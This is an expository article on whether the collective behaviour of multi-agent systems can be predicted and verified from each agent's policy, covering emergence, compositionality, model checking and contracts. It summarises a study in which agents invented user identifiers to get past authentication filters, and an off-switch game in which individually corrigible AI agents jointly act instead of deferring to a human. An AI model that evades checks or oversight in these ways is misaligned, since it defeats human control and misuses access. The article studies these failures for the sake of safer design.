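# Anticipating and verifying the collective behaviour of multi-agent systems from the policies of individual agents

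## Agents, policies and what "emergent" means

A multi-agent system is a group of agents, such as vehicles, robots, trading programs or software assistants, that act in a shared environment and respond to one another. Such systems can behave in ways that none of their members does alone. Cars form traffic jams, birds form flocks, and computers on a network synchronise and overload it. The people who build or approve a multi-agent system usually know a lot about each agent, because they wrote it, trained it or tested it. Computer scientists, complexity researchers and philosophers, often using different terms, have all studied whether that knowledge is enough to predict what the group will do, and how anyone could check the prediction.

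### Two booksellers

In the spring of 2011, two booksellers on Amazon formed a system small enough to analyse. Both offered a new copy of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print classic of developmental biology, and both apparently let a program set the price. Eisen (2011), in *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, tracked the listings daily and worked out the pricing rules. Once a day, the seller profnath set its price to 0.9983 times the price of its rival, bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook set its own to 1.270589 times profnath's new price. The price peaked on April 18 at $23,698,655.93, plus $3.99 for shipping.

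Each program here is an agent. Its policy is the rule by which it chooses its next action, given what it has observed so far, and here that rule is a single multiplication. The environment is whatever the agents act on and observe, which here means the public listing and the timetable on which each program reads it. The joint behaviour is the resulting sequence of price pairs. A system property is a statement about the joint behaviour, such as "neither price ever passes $1,000".

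The two factors multiply to about 1.268, so every daily round raised both prices by roughly 27 per cent. At that rate, a copy priced at $134.97 reaches the April peak in about 51 days. On April 19, however, profnath's price fell to $106.23, a drop that multiplying by 0.9983 could not have produced. Eisen concluded that somebody had noticed. The rules he inferred had fitted the listings perfectly for a week, but they left out one part of the system, an owner who could step in.

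### Three questions that people run together

If a seller had tested one of these programs before release, with no other seller active, the program would have had no rival price to multiply and would have done nothing. Even against a rival with a fixed price, it would have adjusted its own price once and stopped. The spiral therefore cannot be predicted from isolated behaviour, meaning what an agent does when no other agents are present or active. But it follows with certainty from the two full policies and the fact that each program reads the other's price daily, and simple arithmetic is enough to work it out.

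Any collective behaviour raises three questions: whether it follows from how the agents behave in isolation, whether it follows from their full policies plus the rules of interaction, and whether anyone can carry out the derivation with the available time and computers. The answers vary independently enough that "nobody could have predicted this" is nearly useless as a finding, since it may mean only that nobody tested the agents together.

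A policy covers situations that never arise when the agent is alone, and these account for most of the difference between the policy and the agent's behaviour in isolation. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, gave its cars a rule to honk when another car reversed too close to them. In a statement carried by Engadget, the company said the rule worked well in the city. The Los Angeles Times' *Driverless Waymo taxis disturb peace, sleep in Bay Area by honking* (2024) reported that after Waymo began parking its cars together in a San Francisco lot, neighbours heard them honking at one another at all hours. Waymo "didn't quite anticipate" this, although it knew about both the rule and the lot and could have worked out the result on paper.

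The rules of interaction are easier to overlook than the policies, because they may appear in no agent's code. During a power failure in San Francisco on December 20, 2025, Waymo's cars treated dark traffic signals as four-way stops, as their software required, and occasionally asked for confirmation that their choice was safe. According to Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025), the company counted 7,000 dark signals that its cars handled successfully, but cars also froze and caused jams. Philip Koopman, an autonomous-vehicle safety specialist, told Fortune (2025) that he saw no apparent software failure in the cars and thought the company lacked the capacity to help so many at once. That capacity couples the cars, because each request competes with the others for attention, and studying the driving software alone would not reveal it.

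When an agent is built on a large language model, nobody can write its policy down as a short rule, so researchers have to measure it.

### Weak emergence, and mere surprise

*Weak Emergence* (Bedau, 1997) defines "emergent" in terms of computation. The definition applies to a system made of parts, with a rule (the "microdynamic") that determines how the states of the parts change from one moment to the next. A large-scale state of the system is weakly emergent if one can derive it from the microdynamic and the external conditions, "but only by simulation", that is, by applying the rule over and over. The external conditions are the starting state and, where the system is open or partly random, every outside input and chance outcome. In a multi-agent system, the microdynamic consists of the agents' policies and the rules of interaction.

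A weakly emergent behaviour therefore does follow from the policies. Bedau distinguished it from strong emergence, the older philosophical idea that a whole can have causal powers over its parts that do not come from the parts, which he found "uncomfortably like magic". Weakly emergent behaviour can be predicted only by working through every step. By contrast, the formula for compound growth gives the booksellers' prices on day 51 without calculating the prices for the 50 days before. Where no such formula exists, predicting further ahead takes more work. The physicist Stephen Wolfram calls this computational irreducibility. Bedau meant it as a fact about the system, not about the people who study it, so even an extremely fast calculator would have to take every step.

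Bedau conceded that there is generally no proof that a shortcut is missing, and he relied on empirical support for his own examples. *Strengthening Weak Emergence* records an objection by the philosopher Jessica Wilson, among others, that a notion defined by what we cannot derive can only describe the state of our knowledge. Bedau would reply that whether a derivation exists is a mathematical matter, regardless of who knows about it. That seems right, but it does not help someone who has to check a real system. In practice, "weakly emergent" nearly always means that people have looked for a shortcut and found none so far, and a new theorem can overturn that finding.

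Engineers often use "emergent" more loosely, to mean whatever the designer did not expect. *Testing for Emergence in Artificial Life* (Ronald, Sipper and Capcarrère) turned this usage into a test for researchers who build simulated creatures. The designer specifies local interactions in one language, and an observer who knows the design describes the behaviour of the whole in another. The behaviour is emergent if the link between the two is so far from obvious to the observer that the behaviour comes as a surprise. One example that passes is a simulated ant that paints cells and turns by a simple rule, and ends up building an endless straight "highway". A robot that follows walls because it both seeks walls and avoids obstacles fails, since an observer who knows those two behaviours can deduce the result. The paper describes simulated flocks as a clear case in 1987 that arguably no longer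 passes, because their wide use in computer graphics has made them familiar.

That last verdict makes the test unsuitable for safety work, because a hazard remains after people get used to it. *Grammar-Based Set-Theoretic Formalization of Emergence in Complex Systems* (Luong, 2014) identifies four meanings of "emergent" in the literature: unexpected; unexpected and undesirable; impossible to anticipate by any analysis simpler than running the whole system; and produced by the components' interactions but not derivable from the individual components. The booksellers' spiral was unexpected, and it was undesirable for anyone who needed the book. It was not weakly emergent (the third meaning), because one multiplication is enough to predict it.

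### A definition that a computer can apply

Szabo and Teo (2015), in *Formalization of Weak Emergence in Multiagent Systems*, wanted a procedure that would pick out emergent states without anyone having to describe them beforehand. They compare two sets. *L*(whole) contains the states that the agents reach together from a given start. To obtain *L*(sum), the computer runs each agent alone in the environment and then overlays the solo runs on one another in every combination. Subtraction leaves the emergent states:

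*L*(emergent) = *L*(whole) − *L*(sum)

Szabo and Teo tested a version of "boids", a well-known simulation of flocking. Each bird steers away from neighbours that are too close, matches the velocity of nearby birds of its own kind, and moves toward them. In one run they placed five ducks and five geese on an 8 by 8 grid and ran the simulation until a state recurred, which happened when step 12 repeated the state of step 4. Eleven of the twelve distinct states did not appear in any overlay of solo flights. Ten of those eleven also met their own criterion for flocking, which was that at least five birds of one kind fly together.

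The overlay takes the most computation. Four birds gave 767 summed states. Ten birds gave 13,314,066, compared with the 26 that the flock actually reached, and the computation took about an hour. To handle larger flocks, Szabo and Teo replaced the overlay with a "degree of interaction", a number between 0 and 1 that measures how far the system has moved from its starting state because of rules that refer to neighbours. They judged this by the birds' positions alone and counted a state as emergent when the number exceeded 0.1. With this method they could analyse up to 1,024 birds on a 128 by 128 grid in about nine hours.

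The 1,024-bird run is therefore evidence about the substitute and hardly bears on the original definition. At that size, the threshold let through all but 12 of the 4,072 states, and Szabo and Teo do not report checking, for any flock, that the threshold and the subtraction select the same states. They acknowledge that the measure depends on which attributes are used and does not cover agents that affect one another only indirectly.

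A deeper mismatch with Bedau's idea is that the subtraction compares joint behaviour with isolated behaviour and does not test for shortcuts. For the two booksellers, it would mark every pair of prices after the first as emergent, since neither program changes its price when run alone, even though a formula gives all of them. Because *L*(whole) comes from running the full system, the procedure can identify emergent states as they occur but cannot forecast them for a system that nobody has simulated.

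### A rule that everyone knows

The agents in the Game of Life are fully specified. The mathematician John Conway devised the game, and Gardner (1970) published its rules. It runs on an unbounded grid of cells, each alive or dead, which all update at once. A live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive and otherwise dies. A dead cell comes alive if exactly three neighbours are alive. If each cell counts as an agent, these rules are its entire policy, with no randomness and no outside input.

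The behaviour of some patterns in the Game of Life can be worked out with a little reasoning. A block of four cells never changes, a row of three flips between horizontal and vertical forever, and the five-cell "glider" regains its shape every four steps, one cell further along the diagonal. *Formal Verification of Emergent Properties* (Boumaza, Tolba and Ober, 2021) treats the flipping row by refinement, a technique for proving that a set of low-level rules fulfils a separately written specification. The R pentomino, which also has only five cells, scatters debris and gliders for 1,103 steps and then settles into a region of 51 by 109 cells. As far as Bedau knew, the only way to learn this is to run it. Knowing the result beforehand removes the surprise but doesn't make the behaviour any less weakly emergent.

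No algorithm can correctly tell, for every Life pattern, whether it will eventually settle down. Conway proved that gliders, along with patterns that emit and absorb them, can work as logic gates, and that enough of these gates make a universal computer inside the grid. A program can therefore be translated into a pattern that settles exactly when the program stops. An algorithm that could tell whether any pattern settles could then also tell whether any program stops, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936. Questions like this, which no algorithm can always answer correctly, are called undecidable. Running the pattern doesn't always give an answer either. Wolfram Science, the online edition of Wolfram's book on such grid systems, shows four starting patterns under one rule. Two die out, after 36 and 1,017 steps, and the fate of the other two is still unclear after a million.

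Some multi-agent systems are predictable even though the theorem rules out a single procedure that works for every pattern. The block and the glider are still predictable, and an engineer can choose policies for which a proof exists instead of having to handle arbitrary patterns. The argument also depends on the grid being unbounded. A grid of 64 cells has 2<sup>64</sup> possible arrangements, about 18 billion billion, so every run must eventually repeat one and then cycle. Szabo and Teo relied on this when they stopped at the first repeated state. Finite systems can therefore be predicted in principle, but the computation required can still be prohibitive.

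Predictions can also be about many runs rather than a single one. Bedau points out that one can watch many random starting patterns, count how often a glider soon appears, and state the frequency as a small statistical law.

### Safety, liveness and the kinds of check

How much a check can establish depends on the form of the property being checked. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) models an execution as an infinite sequence of states and a property as a set of such sequences. A system has the property if every execution it can produce is in the set.

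A safety property requires that something bad never happens. Formally, if an execution σ lies outside the set *P*, then σ has some finite opening stretch α such that αβ lies outside *P* for every continuation β. The violation occurs at an identifiable point, and nothing later can undo it. A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens. Formally, every finite stretch α has at least one continuation β such that αβ lies in *P*. No finite run can show a violation, because the good event may still happen later.

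"No two vehicles collide" is a safety property, and "every vehicle eventually gets through the junction" is a liveness property. Four cautious cars that each wait for the others to go first never collide, but they never get through either, and no finite recording can prove that they never will. "Every vehicle gets through within ten minutes" is a safety property, because once a vehicle has waited ten minutes, the requirement has failed and nothing that happens later can change that. A test can therefore catch stuck cars if the requirement includes a deadline. Alpern and Schneider also proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property, so a mixed requirement can always be split and its parts treated separately.

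Proving safety means finding an invariant, a condition that holds at the start, remains true after every step and rules out the bad event. Proving liveness typically means finding a quantity that keeps shrinking but cannot shrink forever, such as the number of cars still ahead in the queue.

- **Proof** establishes that every execution of a mathematical model has the property, even if the model has infinitely many states, and in some cases for every number of agents above a threshold.
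- **Model checking** is an automatic search of all reachable states of a formal model, and it either establishes the property for that model or produces a run that violates it, provided the search can finish.
- **Testing** can reveal a violation of a safety property in the runs that someone tries, and establishes nothing about the others.
- **Monitoring** follows the system in use and can report a safety violation when it occurs, in the one run that is actually under way.

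Proofs and model checks apply to the real system only as far as the model matches it. Tests on the real system avoid that problem, but they can miss the behaviour that matters. Boumaza and colleagues favour formal methods because, they argue, random exploration may never find that behaviour.

The booksellers show how easily that happens. If the requirement is that neither price ever exceeds $1,000, and bordeebook's price starts at $134.97, a week-long test would find no violation, because the price is still only about $904 after eight daily rounds. A monitor would raise the alarm in the ninth round, when the price reaches about $1,147. Someone trying to prove the requirement would have seen before the first round that the proof fails, because the two factors multiply to more than 1.

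## Deciding whether a property can be checked one agent at a time

Checking agents one at a time takes far less work than checking them all together, so it is worth finding out early whether separate checks are enough for a given property. To find out, one can write the property as a statement about the agents' joint behaviour, derive from it what each agent must do, and check whether these local requirements together imply that statement.

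### From a joint requirement to local ones

Suppose two robots work in two rooms that share a doorway only one robot wide. The joint requirement is that they are never in the doorway at the same time. The local rule "never enter the doorway while the other robot is in it" does not guarantee this, because both robots may see an empty doorway and enter at the same moment. A stricter pair of local rules does guarantee it. Robot 1 may be in the doorway only during odd minutes, and robot 2 only during even ones. If each robot keeps its own rule, the joint requirement must hold, so each robot can be checked separately. However, the robots need a shared clock and sometimes have to wait in front of an empty doorway.

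A property is compositional if the whole system has it whenever each agent, checked separately, has it. "Checked separately" can mean testing the agent with no other agents active, or showing that it meets its requirement whatever the other agents do. A Waymo car alone in a parking lot would have passed any test for noise at night, but it would have failed a check that covered everything other cars might do, including reversing towards it.

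Altmann, Schönberger and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence in Multi-Agent Systems*, put the gap between joint and local requirements into a formula. *F* is a specification that a policy either meets or fails, π<sub>1</sub> to π<sub>N</sub> are the agents' policies, and π is the joint policy that results from running them together. They call a property emergent if

*F*(π) ≠ *F*(π<sub>1</sub>) ∧ … ∧ *F*(π<sub>N</sub>)

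where ∧ means "and". In the worrying case, every agent meets its own specification and the group fails. Altmann and colleagues trace this to two approximations. Developers split the intended global specification into one specification per agent, and usually lose part of it on the way. Then they build or train a policy for each local specification, which the policy meets only most of the time. Better training makes a policy fit its local specification more closely, but it cannot restore what the split left out.

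They demonstrated this with pairs of agents on small grids. Each agent earned 50 points for reaching a target and lost 1 point per step, and the researchers derived each policy without considering the other agent. On one grid, the agents had to collect coins as quickly as possible. In the layout that the paper follows step by step, both went for the same coin, and the agent that arrived late trailed behind the other and never collected a coin. Clearing the grid took 20 steps. Similar behaviour appeared in 15 of 20 random layouts.

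The other grid has two rooms joined by a doorway, and each agent's target is in the other agent's room. Both agents start equally far from the doorway, arrive together and block each other until the program ends the run after 30 steps. Either agent alone would have walked straight through. When the researchers sent one of the trained agents on a short detour, the pair reached both targets in 13 steps on average. They could design that detour because they had already watched the agents get stuck. Their method can fix a known problem, but finding the problem still requires running or analysing the agents together.

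Translating the property into a formal language can also introduce errors, particularly if a language model does the translating. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing the behaviour of LLM agents, which are large language models that act through tools or messages in pursuit of a task. On one benchmark it cites, GPT-4o, a model from 2024, translated planning problems into a formal language with valid syntax 96.1 per cent of the time, but only 24.8 per cent of the results had the right meaning. The best specially trained model reached 34.2 per cent. Newer models may well do better, but whenever the formula is wrong, a model checker can correctly find no violation of it while the system does what the formula was supposed to exclude.

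### Which properties compose

| Kind of property | Example | Are separate checks enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on an agent's own actions | No agent sends more than 10 requests a minute | Yes, if each agent keeps the limit whatever the others do |
| Constraint between agents | No two vehicles collide | Only with local rules that imply the constraint |
| Liveness | Every vehicle eventually gets through | Usually not, because agents can wait for one another |
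| Information flow | Outsiders learn nothing about secret inputs | Generally not if outputs feed back into inputs, with some exceptions |
| Reachable capabilities | The agents cannot leak customer records | Not if a capability has several joint prerequisites |
| Equilibrium behaviour | Every agent waits for human approval | Yes if the payoffs add up, otherwise not in general |

Limits on an agent's own actions are easy to check one agent at a time. If an agent never sends more than 10 requests a minute, whatever messages it receives, it will stay within that limit alongside any other agents. These limits also add up, so 100 such agents never send more than 1,000 requests a minute in total. A cap on how often each Waymo car could ask for confirmation would have let the company calculate the maximum load on its staff during the San Francisco power failure.

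Restricting an agent's individual actions may not produce the result the user wants. Dantas and colleagues describe a study of agents handling customer transactions, in which a filter stopped up to 94 per cent of forbidden actions. In most settings, the agents still completed fewer than 5 per cent of their tasks both safely and correctly. When the filter blocked one route, they invented user identifiers to get past the authentication checks. These figures come from a single study of two models, and the survey gives the finding its lowest grade of certainty. The study also covered only agents working alone, but if checking each action does not ensure that one agent completes its task safely, there is little reason to expect it to do so for a group of agents.

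A constraint between agents is not a property of any single agent, so someone has to devise local rules that imply it, like the timetable for the doorway. Rules that ignore what the other agent is doing tend to waste time or space. Making the rules depend on the other agent's behaviour is more efficient, but checking one agent then requires an assumption about the other.

Liveness is even harder to check one agent at a time, because what an agent can guarantee about its own progress usually depends on the progress of others, and these dependencies can form a circle. The timetable keeps the robots from colliding, but it does not get them through the doorway, because robot 1 can stand just outside during the even minutes and block robot 2's way out. Both of Altmann's agents keep the promise "I will go through once the way is clear", but neither clears the way, so neither ever has to go through.

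### Secure components, insecure whole

The classic failures of composition come from computer security. Information-flow security deals with systems that have secret ("high") and public ("low") inputs and outputs, and it requires that people who see only the low side learn nothing about the high side. *Multilevel Security*, a chapter of Ross Anderson's textbook *Security Engineering*, has an example small enough to work through. A device combines two secret inputs, H1 and H2, and encrypts the result with a random key R that it uses only once. It sends the encrypted result to a public output L, and a copy of the key to a secret output H3. For single bits, with ⊕ standing for "exclusive or" (1 if exactly one of the two bits is 1, otherwise 0),

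L = H1 ⊕ H2 ⊕ R  and  H3 = R

Because R is random, L is 0 or 1 with equal probability whatever the secrets are, so the device is provably secure. Connecting H3 to H2 leaks a secret, though it looks harmless because both lines carry secret data. H2 now equals R, so the two copies of R cancel out and the public line carries the secret input, L = H1 ⊕ R ⊕ R = H1.

Information flow also falls outside the division into safety and liveness, as McLean (1994) argues in *A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets*. Suppose that whatever a low-level user sees must be compatible with every possible secret input. A system that can produce every conceivable run satisfies this requirement. If we remove all runs except those in which each secret input appears on the public output one step later, the remaining system leaks everything, even though the secure system could also produce each of its runs.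 The leak comes from the missing runs, so it can't be found by checking each run separately. Alpern and Schneider define a property as a set of acceptable runs, so no property in their sense can express this requirement.

This means that a test or monitor that looks at one run at a time cannot establish a leak of this kind, because doing so requires comparing runs. It also means that an apparently harmless change, such as replacing a random choice with a fixed one, can make a secure system insecure.

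Whether these properties hold for the combined system depends heavily on how its components are connected. McLean found that they generally hold when two systems run side by side without communicating, or when one passes its output to the other, but generally fail when there is feedback, where each system's output reaches the other's input. Zakinthinos and Lee (1995) proved that noninterference, the requirement that high-level activity makes no difference to what low-level users see, composes without feedback. They also gave a way of connecting systems that preserves it when there is feedback. Some stronger properties compose with or without feedback, including "restrictiveness", which McCullough (1990) proposed partly for that reason in *A hookup theorem for multilevel security*.

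Software in actual use has the same problem. In *Compositional Information-flow Security for Interactive Systems*, Rafnsson and Sabelfeld showed that two programs can each satisfy the security condition that tools such as Jif and SPARK Examiner enforce, yet form an insecure system when they run in parallel. Agents that respond to one another are connected by feedback almost by definition, so we can predict little about what the group will leak from a security certificate for each agent, unless the certified property is one that still holds under feedback.

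### Two agents and an off switch

Corrigibility is the property that an AI agent allows humans to oversee it, modify it or shut it down. In *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026) ask whether a group of corrigible agents is also corrigible. They start from an older model with one agent and one human. The agent can act, switch itself off, or wait and let the human decide. Acting is worth *u* to both of them and switching off is worth 0. The human knows *u*, but the agent has only a belief about it. The agent counts as corrigible if it expects waiting to be at least as good as either alternative.

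If the human never errs, waiting is always at least as good, because the human allows the action when *u* is positive and stops it when *u* is negative. To model a human who does err, Agrawal and colleagues let the human approve the action with probability

e<sup>*u*/β</sup> / (e<sup>*u*/β</sup> + 1)

where a larger β means more mistakes. Waiting now has a cost, since the human may stop a good action. Suppose that the agent's belief about *u* is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The agent then waits exactly when

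|μ| ≤ σ² / 2β

At the upper limit, the human is expected to prevent losses and benefits of equal size. With σ and β both equal to 1, an agent waits if it expects its action to be worth between −0.5 and 0.5. An agent that is surer of its estimate, or that trusts the human's judgement less, waits in fewer cases.

An agent's best choice may depend on what the others choose. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices in which no agent could do better by changing only its own. Agrawal and colleagues call an agent individually corrigible if it is willing to wait when all the others are off. They call the group corrigible if everyone waiting is an equilibrium and no equilibrium has an agent that strictly prefers acting or switching off to waiting. They consider only equilibria in which agents do not randomise.

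In an earlier version of the paper, Agrawal and colleagues imagine two countries whose AI systems, A1 and A2, both detect a threat to the world's undersea cables. In each cell, A1's payoff comes first.

| | A2 acts | A2 waits | A2 is off |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A1 acts** | 3, 3 | 4, 2 | 4, 0 |
| **A1 waits** | 2, 4 | 6, 6 | 5, 0 |
| **A1 is off** | 0, 4 | 0, 5 | 0, 0 |

If A2 is off, A1 gets 5 for waiting and 4 for acting, so it waits. The game is symmetrical, so both systems are individually corrigible. If A2 waits, A1 gets 6 for waiting and 4 for acting, so it still waits. But if A2 acts, A1 gets 2 for waiting and 3 for acting, so it acts. "Both wait" and "both act" are therefore equilibria, and the second makes the group incorrigible by definition.

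That does not mean the two systems will act. Suppose A1 assigns probability *p* to A2 acting and 1 − *p* to A2 waiting. A1's expected payoff is then 3*p* + 4(1 − *p*) = 4 − *p* from acting and 2*p* + 6(1 − *p*) = 6 − 4*p* from waiting, so acting is better only if *p* is greater than 2/3. The payoffs make two outcomes stable, and which one occurs depends on what each system expects of the other.

The version published at AAMAS has a more troubling example, in which "both act" is the only equilibrium. Two agents each control one advertising campaign, and one marketing manager oversees both. If both campaigns run, the firm splits its budget and earns 0.4*u*<sub>1</sub> + 0.6*u*<sub>2</sub>. Each agent expects 0.48 from its own campaign and −0.48 from the other's, with a variance of 1, and β is 1. Because 0.48 is below 0.5, each agent waits when the other is off. When both are active, an agent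 that waits leaves the manager free to run only the other campaign, which the waiting agent expects to lose money. Each agent therefore launches its own campaign to prevent that.

Agrawal and colleagues also provide a test that predicts this from the beliefs and payoffs. If agent 2 acts, agent 1's decision depends on how much its own action adds to the outcome. This marginal contribution is *z* = *f*(*u*<sub>1</sub>, *u*<sub>2</sub>) − *u*<sub>2</sub>, where *f* is the payoff when both act. Agent 1 waits exactly when its belief about *z* passes the test for a single agent. For the advertising agents, *z* = 0.4*u*<sub>1</sub> − 0.4*u*<sub>2</sub>. If the two payoffs are independent, *z* has a mean of 0.384 and a variance of 0.32, which makes the limit 0.16. The mean is more than twice that, so agent 1 acts.

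Corrigibility does compose if the payoffs add up. In that case *f*(*u*<sub>1</sub>, *u*<sub>2</sub>) = *u*<sub>1</sub> + *u*<sub>2</sub>, so the marginal contribution is just *u*<sub>1</sub> and the other agent does not affect the choice. Individual corrigibility is then necessary and sufficient for group corrigibility, for any number of agents and almost any beliefs. If the payoffs combine in another way, the calculation also depends on what an agent believes about the other's action, which a check of the agent in isolation does not examine.

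Agrawal and colleagues call the additive case "knife-edge" because small departures from it can break the result. In their example, an agent expects 0.4 from its own action, and acting together adds a constant 0.15. The total of 0.55 exceeds the limit of 0.5, so the agent acts if its partner does. But this agent was already close to the limit. By the same formula, an agent that expected 0.1 would keep waiting unless the constant exceeded 0.4. A particular pair of agents may therefore be far from the limit even though the general theorem is fragile, and anyone who knows their beliefs and payoffs can calculate how far.

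The advertising example also depends on the manager making mistakes. If the manager always picked the best remaining option, waiting would be at least as good as acting for every possible pair of payoffs, so no belief could make acting better. In the undersea cable example, the problem is instead that the two countries want different things. It would help to know which problem a real system has, since better human judgement does little to resolve a conflict of interest.

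### Harmless capabilities that combine

In *Safety is Non-Compositional*, Spera (2026) studies what agents are able to do, rather than what they choose to do, as in the off-switch game. The model is a capability hypergraph, a set of capabilities together with a set of rules. Each rule lists prerequisites and results, and anyone who has all the prerequisites also gets the results. The closure of a set of capabilities is everything one can reach from it by applying the rules until nothing new appears. A set is safe if its closure contains no forbidden capability.

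Spera's counterexample has three capabilities, *u*<sub>1</sub>, *u*<sub>2</sub> and *f*, of which *f* is forbidden. Its only rule is that *u*<sub>1</sub> and *u*<sub>2</sub> together give *f*. For instance, *u*<sub>1</sub> could be access to customer records, *u*<sub>2</sub> the ability to send email outside the company, and *f* the ability to leak the records. An agent with only *u*<sub>1</sub> is safe, and so is an agent with only *u*<sub>2</sub>, but together they can reach *f*. This could not happen if every rule had just one prerequisite, because any capability the group could reach could also be reached by one of its members alone.

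The closure is easy to compute:

1. Give each rule a counter that starts at its number of prerequisites, and put the starting capabilities in a queue.
2. Take a capability from the queue, and lower the counter of every rule that needs it by one.
3. When a counter reaches zero, add that rule's results to the queue, leaving out any that have been in it before.
4. When the queue is empty, look for forbidden capabilities among everything that passed through it.

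With *n* capabilities and *m* rules of at most *k* prerequisites each, the running time grows in proportion to *n* + *mk*. In Spera's example, a travel-booking system starts with two capabilities, understanding the request and looking up the customer's profile. After five rounds of applying the rules, it has all twelve. The last is a discounted package, which requires a flight booking, a hotel booking and insurance. To check a group of agents, one pools their capabilities and runs the procedure once. This assumes that the agents can and will share everything, so it can raise false alarms about agents that never communicate.

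The paper's further complexity results need some correction. Deciding whether a given capability is reachable is P-complete, which means that a computer can do it in polynomial time, but that using many processors probably doesn't speed it up much. Spera also proposes to compute in advance a list of all minimal unsafe sets, which are unsafe sets that become safe if they lose any one member. One can quickly check whether a given set belongs on this list by computing its closure, and then computing it again with each member left out in turn. For a set of 20 capabilities, that takes 21 quick runs. According to the paper, however, this check is coNP-complete, which would put it among the hardest problems in a class for which nobody knows a fast general algorithm. That cannot be right unless every problem in the class has a fast algorithm.

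The list can become very long. If a forbidden capability has 20 prerequisites, each obtainable in two alternative ways, the list has at least 2<sup>20</sup> entries, which is more than a million. But checking one particular group does not require the list.

Another theorem in the paper states that capabilities have diminishing returns, meaning a new capability never adds more to a larger collection than to a smaller one. The three-capability example contradicts this. Starting from nothing, *u*<sub>1</sub> alone adds one capability and *u*<sub>2</sub> alone adds one, but the two together add three. The paper's guarantee for picking new capabilities greedily, one at a time, depends on this theorem, so it fails too. The closure algorithm and the counterexample to composition do not depend on the theorem.

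Spera acknowledges that logicians and security researchers have long known about this kind of failure, and presents the application to AI agents as new. To find out how common joint prerequisites are, Spera examined 900 records of multi-step tool use from two public benchmarks. Of these, 383 (42.6 per cent) had at least one. The share was 47.4 per cent in ToolBench and 36.5 per cent in TaskBench. One team labelled all the data, using an automatic rule for ToolBench, and a planned replication on two other benchmarks was still pending. The figures include ordinary dependencies, such as needing both a price and a visa check before booking a flight. They show that real tasks often have the structure that makes the failure possible, but do not measure how often agents combine to do something forbidden.

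### Failing to compose is not the same as being unpredictable

Testing each agent alone would miss all of these failures, but they are easy to predict from the system as a whole. One line of algebra is enough to reveal the encryption device, the table of nine payoffs to find both equilibria of the cable game, and a single closure run to find the forbidden capability. None of these behaviours is weakly emergent, and neither is the booksellers' price spiral.

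Spera concludes that validating components individually gives no formal guarantee about the system, however carefully people design them. This is true if "individually" means in isolation. But in both of the main counterexamples, one can find the problem by checking how a single agent would behave given what another might do. One can ask what A1 does if A2 acts, or whether the agent with *u*<sub>1</sub> could reach something forbidden if another agent supplied *u*<sub>2</sub>. A check that covers everything the others might do would include these questions. It would also fail the agent with *u*<sub>1</sub> in a system where nobody has *u*<sub>2</sub>, so engineers often prefer to state an explicit assumption about the other agents in a contract.

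Asking about every possible response soon becomes a lot of work. In the cable game, each system has three choices, so A1 has only three situations to respond to. With ten such agents, each faces 3<sup>9</sup>, or 19,683, combinations of the others' choices, even if each agent decides only once. Agents that remember earlier events face many more.

### The price of checking agents together

A model checker that treats the agents as one system has to deal with their joint states, each of which records the state of every agent at one moment. Each added agent multiplies the number of joint states by its own number of states, a problem researchers call state explosion. Ten agents with 100 states each have 100<sup>10</sup> = 10<sup>20</sup> joint states. A computer that examined a billion of them per second would need about 3,200 years, or about 320,000 years with an eleventh agent.

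The figure is an upper limit, and many systems, such as Szabo and Teo's flock of ten birds, reach only a tiny part of it. Model checkers can also treat many similar states as one. But known complexity results, several of which Dantas and colleagues collect, show that nobody can rely on this in general. For a single agent, the time needed to check a property in CTL, a standard logic for statements about what can or must happen, grows polynomially with the size of the model. For several agents running concurrently, the problem is PSPACE-complete in the size of their separate descriptions, and all known algorithms for it take exponential time in the worst case.

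When the agents' policies are not fixed, a harder question is whether some of the agents have a strategy that would force an outcome whatever the others did. Logicians express such questions in alternating-time temporal logic, or ATL. If all agents can see the full state, checking an ATL property takes time polynomial in the size of the joint model, which for the ten agents may already have 10<sup>20</sup> states. Checking a property in ATL\*, a more expressive version, is 2EXPTIME-complete, so the time can grow as an exponential of an exponential. If agents cannot see one another's internal states but remember everything they have observed, checking ATL becomes undecidable.

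Dantas and colleagues regard this last situation as the realistic one for LLM agents, which do not see one another's reasoning. Their view is too pessimistic in two respects. An agent with a fixed amount of memory cannot remember everything, so the undecidability result does not apply to it, although the search may still be far too large to carry out. And if the policies are already known, there is no need to search through all possible strategies. Checking what these particular agents will do together is then the ordinary model-checking problem, which is PSPACE-complete.

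Current practice is far from even that. The survey found that verified LLM-agent systems handle plans of about 5 to 30 actions. It includes only two studies that verify multi-agent systems, and both merge everything into a single automaton instead of modelling concurrent agents. There may be others, because one person did most of the screening and a later check found 11 relevant papers that the survey had missed. The program AgentProof can check workflow graphs with up to 5,000 nodes in under a second, but only if the developers fix the workflow in advance.

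Developers who can set rules in advance, such as a timetable, can often avoid the joint search. The timetable would rule out a collision at the doorway even if each of the two robots had thousands of internal states, because the proof refers only to the clock and the doorway. The developers or others checking the system must still establish that each robot keeps to its assigned minutes, which depends partly on whether the other robot leaves the exit clear.

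## Proving a system property from a contract on each agent

A contract pairs a guarantee about one agent's behaviour with the assumption about the other agents on which that guarantee depends. For example, the contract for robot 1 could guarantee that it leaves the doorway by the end of every odd minute, on the assumption that robot 2 keeps the exit clear. An engineer can check robot 1 against this contract without knowing how robot 2 works, and separately check that robot 2 keeps the exit clear. Computer scientists call this assume-guarantee reasoning.

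### The basic rule

The notation ⟨*A*⟩ *M* ⟨*P*⟩ means that any system that contains the agent *M* and satisfies the assumption *A* also has the property *P*. For two agents, *M*<sub>1</sub> and *M*<sub>2</sub>, the basic rule requires two checks:

1. ⟨*A*⟩ *M*<sub>1</sub> ⟨*P*⟩: *M*<sub>1</sub> ensures *P* wherever *A* holds.
2. ⟨true⟩ *M*<sub>2</sub> ⟨*A*⟩: *M*<sub>2</sub> ensures *A* without assuming anything.

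If both succeed, the two agents together have the property *P*. *M*<sub>2</sub> ensures *A* in any surroundings, so *A* holds when it is paired with *M*<sub>1</sub>, and *M*<sub>1</sub> ensures *P* wherever *A* holds.

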